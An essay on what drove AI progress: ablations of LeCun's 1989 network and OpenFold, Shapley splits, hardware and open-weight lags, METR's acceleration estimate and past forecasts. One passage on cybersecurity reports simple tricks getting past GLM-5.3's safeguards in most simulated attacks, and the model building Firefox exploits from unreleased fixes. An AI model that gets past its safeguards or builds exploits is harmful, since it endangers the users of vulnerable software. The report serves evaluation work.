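A case history can show when each input became available, but not what would have happened without it. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012 with faster chips, more labelled photographs and better training methods than anyone had in the 1990s. Because all three had changed, the win doesn't show how much each contributed.

One way to measure how much an input contributes is to repeat old work with only that input changed. This is easy for ordinary software, because old programs often still run. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, describe a study in which Thorsten Koch and colleagues ran new solvers on old computers and old solvers on new ones. (Solvers are programs that find the best answer to problems such as planning deliveries.) Over about two decades, better computers made solvers about 20 times faster.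 Better algorithms made them another 9 times faster on one standard type of problem, and about 50 times faster on a harder type in which some quantities must be whole numbers.

Researchers have to retrain a neural network for each combination of inputs. They have done this for a network from 1989, which took little compute, and for AlphaFold 2, which took much more.

### A digit reader from 1989

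In 1989 LeCun's team trained a convolutional network with 9,760 parameters to read handwritten digits from zip codes. It learned from 7,291 images, each 16 pixels square. Training took three days on a workstation, and the network misread 102 of 2,007 test digits. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2022) rebuilt the network and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds.

The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy used digits from MNIST, shrunk to the same size. He also guessed some details that the 1989 paper left out, such as how two layers were connected. His copy made 82 errors, which is the fair baseline for the later versions because they used the same substitute digits. He then added modern methods one after another.

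| Version of the network | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
| With a modern way of scoring its answers during training | 87 |
| With AdamW, a newer algorithm for adjusting the parameters | 72 |
| With training images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
| With dropout and a simpler formula for each unit's output | 32 |

After the first change, the network got every training image right but did slightly worse on new ones, a clear case of overfitting. The last two changes both reduce overfitting. Shifting the images gives the network slightly different copies to learn from, so it can't simply memorise the originals. AlexNet relied on dropout for the same purpose. Overfitting is mainly a problem when data is scarce, so these methods partly made up for a small dataset.

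They also needed more computation. Karpathy's final version went through the training images 80 times instead of 23, and he estimates that this would have lengthened the 1989 training from three days to almost 12. A team could have done that on the original workstation, so this improvement didn't require better chips.

They might have been needed to find it, though. At three days a run, one workstation could test about 120 ideas in a year, while Karpathy's laptop could do that many runs in three hours. Karpathy also knew which ideas had worked for other people. LeCun's team would have had to discover dropout, which Hinton's group published only in 2012.

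More data helped too. When Karpathy trained the copy of the 1989 network on 50,000 images, about seven times as many as in 1989, it made 54 errors. With both the extra data and the modern methods, it made 24. But the run with extra data changed two inputs at once, because it also used more computing. It went through the larger set 100 times, which is about 30 times as much training as in 1989 and would have taken three months on the old workstation.

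By then Karpathy was running out of easy improvements. Some well-known later methods help mainly in much larger networks, and a transformer about as small as the convolutional network did worse. He concluded that further large gains would need a bigger network, and therefore a bigger computer.

The input that was missing in 1989 therefore depends on the target. LeCun's team lacked only the ideas to get down to 32 errors, but it would also have needed better hardware to get well below 24. Karpathy gives only one result for each version, so a difference of a few errors could be luck.

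### How many protein structures were enough?

AlphaFold 2 learned from about 132,000 measured protein structures, which had taken laboratories decades to collect. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) tested whether it needed so many by rebuilding AlphaFold 2 and training it from scratch on random subsets of the structures, without changing the network's design.

They scored predictions from 0 to 1 by how well they reproduced the distances between nearby amino acids. Trained on all the data, the network peaked at 0.83 in the early phase of training. With 10,000 protein chains, or 7.6% of the data, it passed 0.81. With 1,000 it reached 0.64. AlphaFold 1 had scored 0.62 in the 2018 CASP contest after training on more than 100,000 chains. Those two scores come from different test proteins and are too close to rank, but the new design did roughly as well as the old one with about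 a hundredth of the chains.

The Protein Data Bank had held that many structures for a long time. *PDB Statistics*, published by the archive's American branch, RCSB PDB, gives the total number of entries at the end of each year. But some entries contain DNA or RNA, and many are repeat measurements of the same protein, so RCSB PDB also publishes a count of protein-only entries and a stricter count of distinct proteins.

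| What is counted | Passed 1,000 | Passed 10,000 | Years from 10,000 to AlphaFold 2's test in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 1993 | 1999 | 21 |
| Protein-only entries | 1993 | 2000 | 20 |
| Distinct proteins | 1994 | 2004 | 16 |

Ahdritz and colleagues used a looser filter for near-identical chains than the one used for the last row, so the best date for 10,000 structures is probably between 2000 and 2004. If so, biologists had enough structures to train a fairly accurate network 16 to 20 years before anyone trained one. For 1,000 structures, the lag is 26 or 27 years.

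These results don't prove that somebody could have built AlphaFold 2 in 2004, partly because the subset runs were short. Fully trained, OpenFold scored about 0.91, the same as AlphaFold 2, but the experiments don't show whether 10,000 chains would have been enough to reach that score. Ahdritz and colleagues note that networks trained so briefly don't learn the rarer features of protein structure.

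The subsets were also more varied than an old archive might have been. In another experiment, a network trained on about 6,400 chains from only a tenth of the known types of fold did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains picked at random. If biologists in the 1990s studied a narrower range of proteins than their successors, the first 10,000 structures would have been less useful than a random 10,000 from today's archive. Training a network on the archive as it stood in 2000 would better test what was possible then.

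The experiment also left the other inputs at their modern levels. Every version of OpenFold could use today's collections of related protein sequences, which contain a lot of information about shape. Researchers had already predicted some structures from such sequences alone, without training on any measured structures. Far fewer sequences were available around 2000, and the statistical methods that separate direct from indirect links did not appear until about ten years later.

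The chips were even further out of reach. Training OpenFold took about 50,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, although it reached 90% of its final accuracy in the first 1,500. The A100 is much faster than the graphics cards LeCun compared with a 1990s workstation, but even at those cards' speed, 1,500 hours of work would have taken the workstation about 17,000 years.

Much of the 16 to 20 years was therefore spent waiting for other inputs, but nobody in 2000 could have known that the archive was already big enough. The number of structures needed depends on the network's design, and AlphaFold 1 apparently needed about a hundred times as many as AlphaFold 2. The arrival formula gives each input one arrival date, but here a better algorithm made the date when the data became sufficient many years earlier.

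### Dividing progress into shares

It is difficult to say what percentage of progress came from each input, because the answer can depend on the order in which the inputs are changed. In Karpathy's results, methods and data together cut the number of errors by 58, from 82 to 24. If the methods are changed first, they remove 50 errors and the data removes the other 8, so methods get 86% of the credit. If the data is changed first, it removes 28 and the methods remove 30, so methods get only 52%.

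A common solution is to average the credit over every possible order, which economists call the Shapley value. Here the methods get credit for an average of 40 errors, or 69%, and the data for 18, or 31%. This treats every order equally, but it hides how much the answer depends on the order.

Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values to divide up progress in recognising ImageNet photographs. They fitted a formula to published results for about a hundred systems, without retraining any of them. The formula predicts accuracy from compute, the number of training images and the year of publication. The year stands in for algorithms, so any steady improvement that compute and data don't explain counts as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI, the research group that published the work, sums up the result as roughly 45% from compute, 45% from better algorithms and 10% from data.

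Those round numbers conceal a wide spread:

| From one system to a later one | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Data's share is zero in the first row because both systems learned from the same 1.2 million photographs, though neither would have worked without them. The share measures how much the growth in data added between two systems, not how much the systems needed data. If the comparison had started before ImageNet existed, data would probably have had a much larger share.

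The estimate for algorithms is also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, but the plausible range is 4 to 25 months.

### Better algorithms or better data?

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms allowed a language model developer in 2023 to match a 2012 model's performance with 22,000 times less compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible by removing them from small models one at a time.

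Most of the inventions made little difference, and few saved even half the compute. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but when the team combined the changes in one model, the gain was only 7.9-fold. Some of the changes evidently solved the same problems, so adding one reduced the gain from the others.

The team then trained models of different sizes and found that the gain from one invention, the switch from LSTMs to transformers, grew with scale. LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extending this trend to the compute typical of notable models in 2023 gives a 352-fold gain for early transformers. Another 3.7-fold gain came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training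 text.

Gundlach and colleagues put the total at 3,360-fold and attribute 88% of it to these two changes, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The two changes would still account for most of the total if the estimated difference between the trends were 25% too high or too low. But the trend for LSTMs comes from training runs more than 100,000 times smaller than those of typical notable models in 2023, and nobody knows whether it holds at that larger scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds the evidence suggestive but, for this reason, cautions against relying on one study.

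If the gains from new algorithms do grow with scale, they are partly due to compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, describes a hypothetical in which developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then only increase compute. By 2025, their models' advantage over LSTMs has grown tenfold. The usual method would count this as seven years of algorithmic progress, although the algorithms stayed the same after 2018.

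The gain also differs between users. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for someone training very small models, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips that Moore's law implies. A small laboratory and a large company could therefore both be right while giving very different accounts of what drove progress. For the same reason, a small test can make an important invention look minor.

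None of these experiments changed the training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. Early language models learned from largely unsorted web pages. Developers now filter the text heavily, pay experts to write examples and use existing models to generate more. Millidge points out that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He suggested testing his claim by training old and new designs on both old and new data, and said he would bet that the data matters more.

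In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one publicly available model design and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. At the largest size they tried, the newest dataset cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold and the newest design cut it 3.7-fold, which suggests that Millidge would have won the bet.

However, the two gains overlap. Multiplying them gives 44-fold, but using the newest design and the newest data together improved efficiency by 57% a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. The result also depends on the test. The models answered fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions, for which carefully chosen English prose is good training data. A more varied dataset with computer code, patents and legal opinions did worse than an older one made up of web pages, but might have done better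 on a programming test.

Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on design was unimportant. Small models have little capacity to spare for low-quality text, so filtering may help them more than it helps large ones. Much of the design work also went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down, and this has almost no effect on the efficiency of a small model. Without that work, developers couldn't have used the extra compute.

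Sometimes a split is little more than an informed guess. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and Karpathy's program nanochat trains an equally good model for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold fall in cost might consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from fitting the software to the chips and 8-fold from better data. Many other combinations of factors would also multiply to 600.

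### When inputs need one another

Removing inputs one at a time can make them look less important than they are if one can substitute for another. Jumper and colleagues found that removing either of AlphaFold 2's two largest sequence collections barely changed its score, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points. Someone who had run only the separate tests might have concluded that neither collection was worth building.

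The opposite happens when every input is indispensable. The railway's crack detector needs an algorithm, a sensor and a dataset. If any one is missing, it finds no cracks, so an ablation would give each input 100% of the credit, or 300% in total. Shapley values bring the total back to 100% by giving each input a third. But a railway that paid to improve only its algorithm would still find no cracks, rather than a third of them.

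The shares also don't measure how long anyone waited. The detector's algorithm arrived 15 years before its dataset, but each input would get the same third of the credit if all three had arrived in the same week. To measure the wait, researchers would have to rebuild a system with only the chips, data and methods available in a given year, then repeat this for later years until it worked. Karpathy's experiment comes closest, because he worked out how long his improved network would have taken to train on the computer that LeCun's team had in 1989.

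## Lags measured in the AI industry today

Some lags in today's AI industry are easier to measure than those before AlexNet and AlphaFold 2, because companies announce when they order chips, open data centres and release models. Researchers have to reconstruct the earlier lags because nobody timed them as they happened.

### Building chips and data centres

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long an AI developer has to wait for more computing power. The wait depends on how much the developer wants to spend.

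| What somebody has to do first | Developer's investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

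The estimates come from individual projects and suppliers' delivery times. Meta, for example, needed six months to add 10,000 GPUs to one of its clusters. Chip-making equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and about two years in total before it is installed and working well. New American chip factories took about 2.5 years to build between 2010 and 2020, and permits can add several more years.

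Individual projects can differ greatly from these averages. xAI built its Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days. Meta's Hyperion, which will use about five times as much power, will take four to five years. It is also unclear when to stop counting for a chip factory, because its first chips come out long before it reaches full production.

Epoch AI expected growth in computing power to slow, since investors wait to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. If three tenfold expansions took a year each, computing power would grow 1,000-fold in three years. If they took one, two and three years, the same growth would take six years. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing hardware around 2030. Epoch AI adjusted for longer waits and moved that date to about 2035.

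There was no sign of a slowdown by late 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments of TPU computing power in a single quarter. But it is too early to call the forecast of a slowdown wrong, because most of the data centres that opened in 2026 were under way a year or two earlier, when budgets were smaller. The new figures are also for computing power, while the forecast was in dollars, and a dollar buys more computing with each generation of chips.

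### From a new chip to a model trained on it

The A100, the H100 and Blackwell are successive generations of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The lags in this table start from the first shipments, which for the H100 and Blackwell came more than six months after Nvidia's announcements.

| Chip | First shipped | Model trained on it | Model released | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | Megatron-Turing NLG (Nvidia and Microsoft) | October 2021 | 17 |
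| A100 | May 2020 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 34 |
| H100 | October 2022 | Inflection-2 (Inflection AI) | November 2023 | 13 |
| H100 | October 2022 | Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 28 |
| Blackwell | Late 2024 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | About 14 |

The first large model on each chip came 13 to 17 months after the chip, with no clear trend. Nvidia helped build the first of these models and had invested in the company behind the second, so other developers may have had to wait longer for their chips. The lags are about twice as long for GPT-4 and Grok 3, which were much closer to the best models of their day. When OpenAI released GPT-4, the A100's successor had been on sale for five months.

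A model's release date is later than the end of its training. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent about seven months testing and adjusting it before release. Excluding those seven months, the lag from chip to trained model was 27 months.

The table is incomplete because developers disclose little. OpenAI said it used Blackwell systems to train GPT-5.3-Codex, but not how much of the training ran on them. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs. Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and seldom says which trained a particular model. Developers usually don't disclose even the amount of compute they used. Epoch AI has estimated the training compute for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, but not for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

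### From the frontier to anyone's computer

After a company releases a frontier model, it takes time for another developer to release an open-weight model that is about as good. Epoch AI measures this lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by four months on average.

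For each date, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and counts the days since the last date on which no model of any kind scored higher. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 and came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. The gap then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

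That example uses a stricter test than Epoch AI's main estimate. For the main estimate, Epoch AI recalculated the uncertain scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time. A model that is probably behind can therefore count as level, and noisier scores make the lag look shorter. If the open-weight model has to have the higher score, the average lag is six months.

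Six months also fits better with how fast the frontier moves. The average gap was 8 points, and according to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months.

Both figures are probably too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their best models to themselves. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, the true gap is three months longer than the gap between release dates.

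The measured lag also depends on the choice of benchmarks. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so models of all ages should not be compared on one fixed set. They add that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight model that drew wide attention in January 2025, whereas the open-weight models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for. The lag in benchmark scores can therefore stay about the same while the lag in usefulness shrinks.

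Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates, which cover different tasks and periods:

| What Epoch AI compared | Published | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Models that fit on one gaming GPU | August 2025 | 6–12 months |
| Open-weight models, 2023 to October 2025 | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models, on photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
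| Open-weight models, on cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The later figures are longer, but the last two cover single skills, so they don't show that open-weight models are falling behind overall.

The cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and is for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that use a security flaw to break into a system) from start to finish on its own. It gave the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Less than five months after the announcement, GLM-5.3 was available with the same kind of ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple tricks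 got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, but Epoch AI also got GLM-5.3 to build working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. The model worked out these exploits from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

Barry's lag is longer than five months because it compares overall scores, and a model can gain a new kind of ability some time before it matches the level of the model that had it first. The shorter lag may be more useful to a government that wants to know how long defenders have.

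### What fits on a gaming card

Most of the best open-weight models are too big for a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI measured the lag for models that fit on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500.

Memory limits the size of the model the card can run. The card has about 29.8 gibibytes (GiB, slightly more than a gigabyte each), of which Epoch AI set aside 6.6 GiB for the text the model is working on and 2 GiB for other software. The remaining 21.2 GiB holds about 40 billion parameters if each is stored in roughly half a byte, much less precisely than during training. LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, fits. In July 2025 it scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

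Epoch AI drew one trend line through the best small models and another through frontier models, and measured the average time lag between them. The lag was between 6 and 8 months on three of its four measures. On the fourth, LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, it was 12.4 months. The longer figure may be closer to what users would notice, because small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, and tuning to a fixed list of questions is probably easier than winning over voters. Small models were catching up on LM Arena, though, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

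The memory assumption suits short conversations, but reasoning models may write 20,000 tokens before they finish. That raises the memory needed for text to about 15 GiB and leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters.

### Lean and computer-checked proofs

A recent example of a software tool as an input is Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The user writes out every step in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the earlier ones. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013. To check modern research, Lean also needs the definitions and theorems that the research relies on. Mathematicians began to collect these in a shared library, mathlib, in 2017, and it now has well over a million lines.

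For several years, people wrote formal proofs by hand. In December 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help checking one of his theorems, which he considered important but wasn't completely sure of. Volunteers finished the formal proof in the Lean proof assistant in July 2022, 19 months later.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to solve three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That was 11 years after Lean began and 7 after mathlib did. Lean helped to find the proofs by rejecting proposed steps that didn't work, and AlphaProof learned from Lean's checks on tens of millions of practice problems. Those checks showed which answers were right, as paid workers' labels had for ImageNet, but they needed no people and contained no labelling mistakes. People still had to translate the contest problems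 into Lean.

A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems in ordinary language, without Lean. So Lean wasn't needed to find proofs, at least at that level, though it may have brought the first success forward by about a year.

By 2026, AI systems were settling famous research problems, and developers often published a formal proof as well. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that OpenAI released a Lean version of its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answer to a problem. That release doesn't show whether the AI also used Lean to test ideas while it worked on the proof. The order of events is clearer for the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant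 subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and computer checkers then verified a formal version, so the software's known role was to check the argument.

Checking mathematical proofs has become much faster. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Referees could not be completely certain it was correct, and Hales and his colleagues did not complete a formal proof, checked by software, until 2014. That lag was 16 years, compared with days or weeks for some of the AI proofs of 2026.

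### Is AI development speeding up?

The most direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

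The public part of the case rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But other ways of analysing the same data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR includes other companies' models, the figure drops to 1.4. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, exaggerating its later progress, or that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

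Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in the speed of progress. That reading doesn't hold once internal models are included.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI helping with the research. If so, AI models have become an input to their successors, and the arrival formula's fixed dates no longer apply. Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

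Progress was already fast in the period METR used for comparison. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. It links the acceleration to reasoning models and the training methods that came with them. The acceleration appeared on three of four measures. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, which developers had not been training models for.

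### OpenAI's sudden improvement

A second sign of acceleration comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Its perplexity is 2, meaning that it predicts as well as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

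*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on part of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. Until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, which lowered perplexity by about 2% a year. After that, it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast, which lowered perplexity by about 14% a year.

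This doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's researchers were working seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, and that once it fixed the problem, it could apply its unused computing power and two years of accumulated research within months.

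That would be an overhang of the kind the theory predicts, and it can look like a large acceleration. Suppose researchers make discoveries at a steady rate, but a fault keeps two years' worth of them out of the company's models. If all of these go into new models in the six months after the fault is fixed, along with the discoveries from those six months, the models gain two and a half years' worth of progress in half a year, which looks like five times the normal speed. If this explanation is right, the loss will soon fall more slowly again, whereas an acceleration driven by AI research would continue.

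The measurement could also mislead. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that the test text is small. Loss also leaves out later stages of training. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the curve doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improve about half as fast as the open-weight frontier.

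Broader scores have not shown the same break. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

### Which lags would get shorter?

Faster progress at the frontier would bring new capabilities sooner, but open-weight models could take longer to match them. Suppose the frontier and the best open-weight models both gain 14 ECI points a year, with the open-weight models 8 points, or about 7 months, behind. If the frontier then speeds up to 28 points a year and the open-weight models don't, the gap grows to 22 points after a year. The open-weight models will then be at the level the frontier passed about 9 months earlier, so the lag will have grown by more than two months. If the open-weight models also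 double their speed and stay 8 points behind, the lag falls to about 3.5 months.

The time from a good test result to dependable use may not be shrinking. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Both are used to estimate the length of the longest tasks a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a person. The benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as the figure from real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that the difference grew between June and October 2026. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and METR's estimate of a doubling covers only well-specified tasks.

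## Forecasts made from inputs, and how they turned out

In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that a computer with the power of a human brain would cost about $1,000 sometime in the 2020s. He was close on the price. Other people who made forecasts from inputs, or from promising demonstrations, have been years or decades too early or too late.

### Comparing computers with the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) began with the retina, because robot vision programs do a similar job. A program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 trillion instructions a second. Moravec then extended the trend in computer prices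 to estimate when $1,000 would buy that much computing power.

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, now does roughly 100 trillion simple calculations a second for under $2,500, not far above $1,000 in 1998 money. A graphics card isn't a whole computer, and its calculations aren't quite the same as Moravec's instructions, but these differences are small for a forecast spanning a quarter of a century.

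His earlier forecasts were much worse. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls thinking in 1974 that a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could build the necessary computer in about ten years. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, from 1978, also concludes that the gap, then a factor of a million, could close within ten years. No such project came, and the computers that AI researchers used hardly got faster for decades. By the mid-1980s Moravec was instead predicting when an ordinary buyer could afford the machine. His answer was 2020 or 2030, and it barely changed afterwards, partly by luck. He raised his estimate of the power needed tenfold and cut the acceptable price to a tenth, which would have delayed the date, but computing got cheaper faster than he had expected.

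Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec expected software to keep up with hardware, as it had in robotics, where a computer doing a million instructions a second could follow a white line and one doing 100 million could follow a road. He also expected researchers to wait for cheap machines, since nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person. Companies have since spent far more than that to train a single model. But he correctly predicted that large computers would do the training and cheaper machines would run copies of the result.

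Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, made similar comparisons in about 2000, and each predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, argued from hardware that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) calls this method's record surprisingly good compared with what most people expected at the time. That verdict is premature because the predicted dates haven't passed, and it comes from forecasters who also expect such AI soon.

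### Cotra's estimate from training compute

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated the computing power needed to train a mind, whereas Moravec had estimated the power needed to run one. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

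Her main calculation starts with the brain, which she put at about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. She allowed the model ten times as much because the network designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain. Networks of the time had a fairly steady ratio of calculations to parameters, so this implied about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The training compute is then:

training FLOP = F × H × KPᵅ

F is the FLOP the model uses in one second of thinking at human speed. H is the horizon, the number of seconds of thinking needed to test whether a change to the model has helped. KPᵅ is the number of these tests that training requires, which grows with the number of parameters, P. If F is 10¹⁶, H is 30 seconds and training requires 3 × 10¹⁴ tests, the total is about 10³² FLOP.

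H could be a second for predicting the next word, or years for learning to run a research programme. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty and made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons. She added three other comparisons with biology and gave each a weight. These are the figures in Epoch AI's summary:

| What Cotra compared training with | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
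|---|---|---|
| One person's brain activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All the nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all of these were far too low.

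To turn her estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI into dates, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that, from 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. She estimated about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

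### What Cotra got wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares these assumptions with what happened. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to improve about 1.3-fold a year, and they improved about 3-fold. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she forecast that effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

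The growth rates mattered more to the forecast than the comparisons with brains and worms that critics had mocked. Suppose the target is 10³⁵ FLOP, a trillion times what OpenAI's GPT-3 took in 2020. Developers would reach it in 2042 at 3.6-fold growth a year, and in 2032 at 10.7-fold growth. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives 2033. An error of a factor of 1,000 in the target would move the date by only about five years at the slower rate and three at the faster one.

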